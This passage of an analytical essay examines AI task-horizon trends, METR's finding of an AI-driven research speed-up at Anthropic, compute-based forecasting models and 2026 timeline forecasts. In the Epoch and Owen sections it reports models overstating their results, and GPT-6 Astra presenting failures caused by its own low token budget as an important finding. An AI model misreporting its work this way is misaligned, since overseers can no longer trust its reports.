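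Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it describes in general terms what Anthropic removed. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would probably show whether RL returns or the supply of tasks is becoming a problem.

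The result also depends on nonpublic models. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. Models released internally since then make that argument much harder to defend. METR's public horizon trend shows no similar change so far. Its fit for 2024 to November 2025 gave a doubling time of about three months. Doubling that pace would cut the time to a month and a half, but the latest estimate is 3.6 months. Changes to the tasks and the long period covered by the fit could hide an acceleration, and Anthropic may have sped up more than other developers.

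AECI covers tasks with checkable answers, so it has the same main limitation as METR's horizons. METR also warned that training may have fitted the models too closely to the benchmarks, and that Anthropic's slow progress in earlier years could make the recent pace look more impressive.

### Whether Anthropic's speed-up is really RL arriving late

Another explanation still attributes most of the change to RL. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread started in 2024), points out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, so the second speed-up could be the result of Anthropic adopting large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI.

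This matters for the trend because AI research labour could keep increasing as models improve, whereas a company can adopt reasoning RL only once. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has joined the steeper trend that OpenAI was already on, and there is no reason to expect a third acceleration.

This explanation has two problems. First, Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's seven-point gain falls inside the slower period that METR used as its baseline. Second, METR saw Anthropic's RL data and still favoured AI labour as the explanation. METR's finding about total training compute is not conclusive, however, because a company can expand RL a great deal within a fixed total. METR also judged that factors unrelated to AI probably contributed to the gains in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's account could still be partly right.

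Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed other possible explanations for the acceleration. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index and may simply have caught up. It may also have raised training compute by an unusually large amount for Mythos, which costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor and could be about five times as large. That would bring forward gains that the company could not repeat at the same rate. METR's finding on compute growth is evidence against this second explanation for the acceleration as a whole, though a single large model could still account for one jump.

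### Can models invent training methods?

AI labour can replace growth in RL compute only if models help find better methods. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether they can by asking models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes, so it is close to the kind of advance that would make RL cheaper.

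According to the full report, Owen (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, ran a broader test, described in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026). It gave 13 frontier models 45 research tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the score is how much of the gap to a perfect result the model closes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, averaging 29.7%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks.

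The pretraining score is probably better than it looks, because a perfect result on some tasks means zero loss. No model can reach that on ordinary text, so even an excellent researcher might close only a small part of the gap. Epoch AI's comparison with a human method is more informative, but it covers only one method, and that method is a high standard because it was a breakthrough that someone chose to publish.

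Neither result contradicts METR's assessment. A researcher whose experiments take a day to set up instead of a week can try many more ideas, even if the model never has a good one. This is consistent with METR's observation that AI had not carried out major training tasks alone. But the speed-up may still depend on people to choose the direction, and a person can think up and interpret only so many experiments.

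### Compute as an input to research

Better methods also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test ideas. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, while playing down the size of individual training runs. A company could therefore keep its final runs below 10<sup>26</sup> operations and still need a fast-growing supply of chips for experiments.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecast on a model in which horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Both horizons and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. From these assumptions, the paper derives that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halved, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months, regardless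 of how much past progress is attributed to algorithms.

METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which fits poorly with a strict version of this view. The model also assumes that AI research labour cannot speed up progress by itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets METR's assessment as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless, but attributes some of the recent speed-up to RL having made progress easier.

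Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some methods may work only at larger scales, so researchers would never discover them without larger training runs. The first doubling of research speed may also have used up the easiest improvements, such as faster coding and less idle time on the chips. After that, further gains from AI labour would depend more on how many experiments a company has the compute to run.

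## Whether the gains reach work that is hard to check

RL improves models most on work that a program can score, and METR's time horizons mostly measure that kind of work. METR's trend could therefore continue for years while models improve much more slowly at other work.

In autumn 2026, METR, Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google all released results on work closer to what people do in their jobs. Models did much worse on it than expected from their time horizons. Whether the growth can last depends on how fast models improve, and it is much less clear that they are improving more slowly on this work.

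### How the trend could leave other work behind

Suppose a research project has two parts, choosing a good question and writing the software to answer it. A model chooses well 40% of the time and gets the software right 50% of the time, so it completes 20% of projects. If RL raises its success with the software to 95%, it completes 38%, and even perfect software would raise that only to 40%. On a benchmark of software tasks, however, its success rate would rise from 50% to 95%, and its measured time horizon would be far longer.

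RL could in principle teach the model to choose better questions too, but something has to score the choices. According to an MIT Technology Review article, summarised by Newsroom America, RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Human graders are also expensive. If an expert needs an hour to judge a research plan, and each training step covers 100 assignments with 16 attempts at each, one step takes 1,600 hours of expert time. AI graders cost much less, but the quality of their judgment then limits the quality of the training.

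Some skills learned on graded tasks may carry over to work that is hard to check. For example, an agent that has learned to catch mistakes in its code might also catch them in a research plan. Nobody has measured how much carries over, though the lack of acceleration on WeirdML may be a sign that the effect is limited.

In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score. Agents could still improve just as quickly on work they do less well. According to METR's January note, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Yet METR found similar exponential trends across the fields it compared.

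The 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer-use horizons equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, computer use reaches each horizon 19 to 24 months after software does. If computer-use horizons doubled only every seven months while software kept its pace, the gap would triple each year. METR's comparison used benchmarks, however, so it provides little evidence about work that has no agreed scoring method.

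### METR's judgment tasks

METR's November update included a few tasks that depend on judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful.

The grades improved over time. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" on this kind of task and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". These grades are consistent with the finding that no design was useful, provided the bar is a minimum standard and METR would adopt only designs well above it.

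In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that is probably the same material. A developer could use such ratings for RL, because a program can score a model by how closely it matches them. The model would then learn to agree with the raters, which is useful only to the extent that the raters are right.

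METR's results don't establish Faisal's (2026) conclusion, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that AI is improving far more slowly where nobody can verify the answer. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on the hard-to-score tasks too. Two verbal grades a year apart can't be converted into a growth rate, because the move from clearly below a standard to slightly above it might be small or very large.

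METR has only a few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. METR can therefore measure growth precisely only where RL is easiest to apply.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch marked the results against requirements it would also apply to an employee. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, more than any other model.

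The models still failed every task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. They often met the easier requirements but missed the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A grader that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report could have passed this work.

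Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. One would expect this if RL had helped most where answers can be checked, but clearly defined work is also easier for other reasons.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with six models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are nearly the same. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

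The models also ranked their own output above better work by humans. This is a particular problem for RL on open-ended tasks, because a developer who replaces human graders with models could reward the faults that the training is supposed to remove.

Epoch's results are weak evidence about growth. Anthropic's best score rose 17 points between the two rounds while OpenAI's did not change, and the tasks may have differed. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test informative but hides some progress, so Epoch could report for a long time that no model passed any task, even as models improved a great deal.

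### What agents complete inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers actually gave to coding agents. The success rates are estimates, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long it estimates they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human help:

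| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours is far below what METR's chart suggests for models with horizons of a day or more. But agents are improving quickly. They did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half that length in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months.

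Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development.

Whether work can be checked doesn't fully explain these two rates. Agents usually failed at tasks involving serving code, even though a program can test whether the code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Such code may have to work with a large existing system and meet requirements that nobody has written down. So part of the shortfall in real work probably comes from complexity and missing context, which would remain even with a perfect grader.

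### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam compares 80% horizons on work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that benchmarks would predict. The benchmark-predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing much more slowly than forecasts assume.

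Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons. For the models that the companies used, this gives the ratios of 33 and 41. For the best model available on 1 September, it gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and benchmark horizons of a little over six hours for the models that the companies used.

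METR's direct measurements support the lower pair of ratios. In November, the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours. An 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter, which would put theirs at about 4.5 to 7 hours, or 22 to 45 times the internal figures. The 26.7-hour reconstruction is about as long as METR's *50%* horizon, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably several times too high.

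In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right measure for his method, because it combines subjects in which a model can be unequally good. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. The two-point gap between the overall and software scores matters little here, because using the software score would shorten the reconstructed horizon by less than a third. The index has risen about 14 points a year and METR's horizons have doubled about 3.3 times a year, so two points correspond to about half a doubling.

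Human completion times are a much larger source of error, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's contractors 10 to 36 hours. Correcting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate also widens the gap. A METR-style curve drawn through OpenAI's two October figures crosses 50% success at about 2 hours 13 minutes, if each figure is placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale. METR's 27 hours is 12 times as long, and the difference between newcomers and experienced staff could explain that entire gap.

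The 12-minute figure is also hard to interpret. Fithian's refit found that METR's tasks get almost no harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, a model with a 12-minute horizon is nearly as capable as one with a 30-minute horizon, so the figure overstates how far behind the model is.

Even taken at face value, a constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at METR's recent pace. That would be an important correction for anyone who expected AI to do a week of a researcher's work now, but not a reason to expect the trend to stop.

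### Is real work improving more slowly?

Naam's claim about growth may matter more than the ratios, but it depends on one company's data from June to October. Faisal reports that the gap between internal horizons and *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that forecasts very rapid progress, has roughly tripled since June. METR's trend would have lengthened horizons only about 2.2-fold in four months. So even if OpenAI's internal horizon had not grown, a tripling would mean the scenario's forecast rose faster than METR's measurements.

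As another test, one can fit separate curves to EconoTimes' figures for March and October and read off the horizon for each month. The second row shows the same calculation, assuming that a tenth of the tasks were impossible, for example because the data an agent needed did not exist.

| Assumption | 50% horizon | Doubling time | 80% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task possible | 51 minutes to 2 h 13 min | 5 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
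| One in ten impossible | 60 minutes to 3 hours | 4.4 months | 15 to 26 minutes | 9 months |

The same four success rates therefore show fast growth at 50% and very slow growth at 80%. Naam's slowdown could be a real reliability problem, with agents learning to finish more long tasks while still failing too many short ones. This would matter a lot to companies that want to stop checking the results.

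The slow growth of the 80% horizon is much less certain. The shortest tasks in these figures take two hours, so a 16-minute horizon is extrapolated to tasks less than a seventh as long. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. If the curve had the same slope in both months, both horizons would have doubled about every 3.5 months, almost exactly METR's rate.

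Impossible tasks make the 80% horizon especially unreliable because it would be zero for every model if a fifth of the tasks were impossible. Benchmark developers try to remove such tasks, but busy researchers assign them by accident. Naam also responds to this objection, and Faisal's adjusted horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI still leaves a large gap. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how many of the tasks were impossible.

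### Which tasks people hand over

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as they learn what it can do. Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, as in OpenAI's data, and these rates never change. If researchers at first assigned only serving code and later made 39% of the assignments monitoring, the overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46%, about as large a rise as OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour tasks.

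The bias could just as easily run the other way, because people who trust an agent more may give it vaguer instructions or harder problems of the same length. The success rate would then rise less than the agent's ability. Either effect can distort the growth rate as well as the level, so OpenAI's figures cannot confirm the pace METR reports, and Naam's cannot refute it.

Measuring an AI's success on assigned tasks also misses the work that people don't give it. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects people to hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify. They would keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. An agent could then complete nearly every task it receives while the pace of a project still depended on people.

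METR's task selection could make its measured trend steeper than the trend for software work as a whole. In the January note, Kwa writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. Tasks that seem further out of reach are less likely to be included.

Task length may not be a good guide to difficulty outside such suites. Kwa cites OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, where a job's price did not correlate with a model's chance of completing it. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa did not know why there was no correlation. If length predicts success so poorly in ordinary paid work, a longer time horizon on METR's chart may be little help in predicting which of those jobs a model can do.

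## What the evidence implies for projecting the trend

Projections of task horizons several years ahead depend mostly on how long the recent pace lasts, and the trend data provide little evidence about that. If growth had returned to its old pace in the middle of 2026, METR's fitted doubling time would hardly have changed. Forecasters therefore rely on theories of what drives growth. Those who expect a slowdown emphasise compute, and many who expect faster growth emphasise AI's contribution to research.

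### Three years from 27 hours

The table projects three years ahead from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. It counts a working year as 2,000 hours. The projections illustrate compound growth and are not forecasts.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Horizon in November 2029 | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | 10 | 27,600 hours | 14 years |
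| 3.6 months for one year, then 7 months | 6.8 | 2,900 hours | 1.5 years |
| 7 months throughout | 5.1 | 950 hours | almost 6 months |

The fastest projection gives a final horizon 29 times as long as the slowest. One extra year at the fast pace triples the final horizon and brings every later milestone forward by about 11 months.

METR's own estimates of the doubling time also differ enough to produce very different projections. Its January estimate of 131 days, for the period since 2023, would extend a 27-hour task horizon to about 8,900 hours over three years. Its estimate of 89 days, for the period since 2024, would extend it to about 137,000 hours.

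An error in the starting level matters less. The largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considered would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, so the true starting point could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Every projection would change by that same factor, however far ahead it went. Being wrong by nine months about when the fast pace ends would have about the same effect.

### If the boost from RL is temporary

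Early in 2026, a forecaster on the online forum LessWrong argued that RL was making horizons grow about tenfold a year. The forecaster expected growth to start slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, because RL would by then take up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers could no longer multiply RL compute cheaply.

The gain would remain after the boost ended. In two years, horizons would double 6.9 times at a doubling time of 3.5 months, compared with 3.4 times at seven months, leaving them about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. On a logarithmic chart, the trend would then return to its old slope but remain two years ahead of its original path.

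The same forecaster noted that developers had achieved this without increasing their compute spending any faster than before. Capabilities may therefore depend less on compute than many people had assumed, because a new method can produce large gains with a small part of the training budget. Another such method could appear after RL, which makes the slowdown less certain. The forecaster also said growth could speed up instead if AI became useful enough to accelerate research, which METR now believes is happening at Anthropic.

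### A model that ties horizons to compute

Whitfill and colleagues predict a slowdown for a broader reason. Their model links horizons to all the compute a developer uses for research and training, and it starts from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*Y* is the 50% horizon and *C* is training compute. *A* measures the quality of algorithms. If *A* doubles, a training run needs half the compute to achieve the same result. *E* is the compute used for experiments. The larger *λ* is, the more extra experiments speed up algorithmic progress. The larger *β* is, the faster new ideas become harder to find.

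Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. More experiments speed up algorithmic progress, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. The two effects come into balance when the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute *R*, then

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R$$

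Here *g* is a growth rate on a logarithmic scale, and *γ* is roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If *γ* is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant because horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. They also checked this against Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families that each use the same training methods across different model sizes. A single slope fitted the 30 data points quite well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, although the horizons levelled off slightly at the top of the range. They inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

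Their estimate of *γ* is about 0.45. With fixed algorithms, doubling the horizon would then take 4.6 times the training compute. They also cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. If the extra compute improves algorithms at that rate, each doubling takes only about 2.2 times the total research compute.

For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, as the press reported it in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The model then gives these delays relative to extending the old horizon trend:

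| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week horizon at 50% | 2 years |
| One-month horizon at 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month horizon at 80% | 7 years |

Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed more because more of the growth they need happens after compute growth has slowed. If *γ* declines as compute grows, as the levelling-off might indicate, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

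These dates already look too late. At 2,000 hours a year, a working month is about 167 hours. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, AI would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2028 even if the doubling time were seven months. For that to happen only in 2033, the doubling time would have to lengthen to more than two years. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative, and horizons have since grown much faster than the trend it started from. A compute slowdown could still cause long delays relative to a faster trend.

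The faster trend is also a problem for the model, because the argument for a constant *γ* depended on horizons and compute both having grown steadily. At 2.2 times the compute per doubling, a doubling every 3.6 months would require research compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year, so something the model omits has probably contributed a lot to the faster trend.

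One omission is the split of training compute between pretraining and RL. If a developer moves compute from pretraining to RL, *C* stays the same, so any gain is counted as better algorithms. If RL compute slowed from growing tenfold every few months to fourfold a year, as in the LessWrong forecast, while total compute grew as fast as before, the model would predict no change in the growth of horizons. The Llama and Qwen results cannot show the effect of the split, because those models differ mainly in how much pretraining they had.

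The measure also excludes inference compute. If newer AI systems reach longer horizons partly by writing more tokens, the forecasting model attributes that gain to training or algorithms. It therefore cannot predict what would happen if developers had enough chips to train better agents but too few to run them on long tasks.

When Whitfill and colleagues include human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. AI research labour could grow much faster than OpenAI's staff. The main model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI labour keeps accelerating progress without a matching increase in compute. Many of the more aggressive forecasts depend on that possibility.

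### Forecasts of continued or faster growth

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reduced the estimated current doubling time of task horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). METR's new suite showed faster growth than the old one, and the latest models were still on the faster trend. At that stage the forecast was mainly an extrapolation of METR's chart.

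The group's target was an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Nobody has a good way to check the required horizon, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in August that there might be no finite horizon that is enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

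They also described strong disagreement about whether horizons should grow faster than exponentially. Small differences in the assumed growth pattern greatly change the projection. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 36 months in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite after three years. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the last, the projected horizon after three years is about 4,200 hours.

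In August, the group therefore added a method that extrapolates coding uplift instead of horizons. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This method avoids having to choose a required horizon, but the uplift estimates rely heavily on surveys in which employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them.

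The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast much faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This means a company would choose a research staff made up only of AIs over the best human researchers working without AI. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. By the group's calculation, AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

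The group's simpler extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. One assumes only that progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The group's full model includes a feedback loop in which better AI researchers produce better models, which then do more of the research. Restricted to simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, it gives a median of February 2027. The median is later if the simulated futures must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May.

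Other forecasters changed their views after the same assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, and that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts partly rest on METR's heavily redacted assessment of one company, so they don't independently confirm faster growth. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, several of them could be wrong for the same reason.

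Cotra gives a different reason to expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide between people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts with clear boundaries. Projects that take many months may mostly be collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work could then make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

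Projections of the trend depend partly on how difficulty for AI changes with the time a task takes humans. Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI, and Cotra's argument suggests the same could be true among very long tasks. If so, horizons would rise quickly there with little improvement in the underlying ability. Alternatively, difficulty could increase more steeply at those lengths, for example if early mistakes become harder to undo. Horizon growth would then slow even if ability kept improving steadily. METR's present tasks are too short to show which is more likely.

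*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with people instead of with a fixed success rate, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The human-relative horizon grows faster at least partly because of how it is defined. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers a person's success rate by 10 percentage points and a model's by 15. If the model improves by 5 points on every task, its 50% horizon grows by a third of a doubling. Its human-relative horizon, the task length at which the two success rates are equal, grows by a whole doubling, three times as much, because the gap between the rates changes by only 5 points per doubling. The human-relative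 horizon may be a better guide to when models overtake people on these tasks, but its faster growth is not evidence that models are improving faster than METR's chart suggests.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also revises an earlier forecast that growth would be a little slower in 2026 than in 2025. It now predicts considerably faster growth in 2026, partly because more useful AIs speed up AI research. It estimates that horizons on easy-to-verify software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times. A gap that large makes it risky to project a single time horizon, since the number depends so much on the type of task.

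### How earlier forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* projected faster growth in task horizons than has occurred. tdo noted in August 2025 that the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was then 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026, so the best models were still almost two doublings short of four hours.

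*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was about 65% of the predicted pace across all of the *AI 2027* scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. Yet in November the group calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because *AI 2027* may have overestimated how capable models would be by then and underestimated how much models of a given capability would help with research.

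Forecasts of slower growth are harder to score. In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 at least once. In March, Cotra, who had joined METR, raised the prediction to more than 100 hours.

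The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January guess. The same is true of the other forecasts below, where a predicted doubling time has been converted into a horizon for November 2026:

| Forecast | Doubling time and starting model | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong forecast after GPT-5, August 2025 | 170 days from GPT-5 | 16 to 24 hours |
| AI Futures Project, before April 2026 | 5.5 months from Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 hours |
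| Cotra, January 2026 | direct guess for the end of the year | 24 hours |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months from Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 to 57 hours |
| Cotra, March 2026 | direct guess for the end of the year | over 100 hours |

The range in the first row comes from METR's two estimates of GPT-5's horizon, on its old suite and its January one.

Forecasters who raised their predictions in spring 2026 ended up further from the horizon METR later measured, but closer to the growth rate it later reported. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported, would give about 54 hours after a year. That is twice the horizon METR measured in November. The measured horizon and the growth rate are hard to reconcile unless the change of tasks lowered the measured horizons.

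The November tasks could easily be harder for their length than the January ones. If they are, the same model gets a shorter horizon on them, and Cotra's January guess may look accurate only because METR changed the test. So I would not treat the table as evidence for the slower forecasts.

### Whether the 2026 models show a slowdown

The 2026 models alone are consistent with either a clear slowdown or no slowdown. The table compares the 27-hour result with those of two earlier models and assumes that the model that achieved it was released in November. If it was released earlier, growth was faster than the table shows.

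| Starting model | Months per doubling, central estimate | Months per doubling, across the starting model's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.1 | 3.7 to 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7.7 | from 3.8 to no growth |

The central estimates look like the slowdown in the LessWrong forecast, but the ranges do not account for the uncertainty in the November figure or the effect of changing the tasks.

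The 27-hour horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time are consistent over the past year only if Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes on the November tasks, half its January estimate. Estimates have changed that much before. In January, METR's new tasks lowered the estimate for the second version of GPT-4 by more than half, though they raised the estimates for recent models.

METR also had little chance of noticing a slowdown for much of the year. Its January tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12, so one more doubling would have exceeded that limit. Until the November update, METR could tell that the best models were very capable, but not whether their horizons were 20 hours or 60.

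### Why a steady trend can hide a break

METR's March 2025 estimate that task horizons double every seven months came from fitting one smooth line to data that included 2024, when growth had probably already sped up. Confirming the speed-up took most of another year and many more models.

A slowdown would be just as hard to see at first. Suppose horizons doubled every 3.6 months from January 2024 until May 2026 and every seven months after that. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models up to November 2026 would give a doubling time of 3.75 months. If the slower pace had begun in November 2025 instead, the fitted doubling time would still be 4.2 months, shorter than METR's estimate for the whole period since 2023 on its January suite.

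The trend can also look exponential while it approaches a limit. A logistic curve is nearly exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by 1 − *Y*/*K*, where *Y* is the current horizon and *K* is the ceiling. If the initial doubling time were 3.6 months and the ceiling were 270 hours, the doubling time would still be only four months when the horizon reached 27 hours. Eleven months later, it would be almost seven months.

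METR does not fit a logistic curve, because it has seen no evidence of slowing and small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the present data cannot rule one out.

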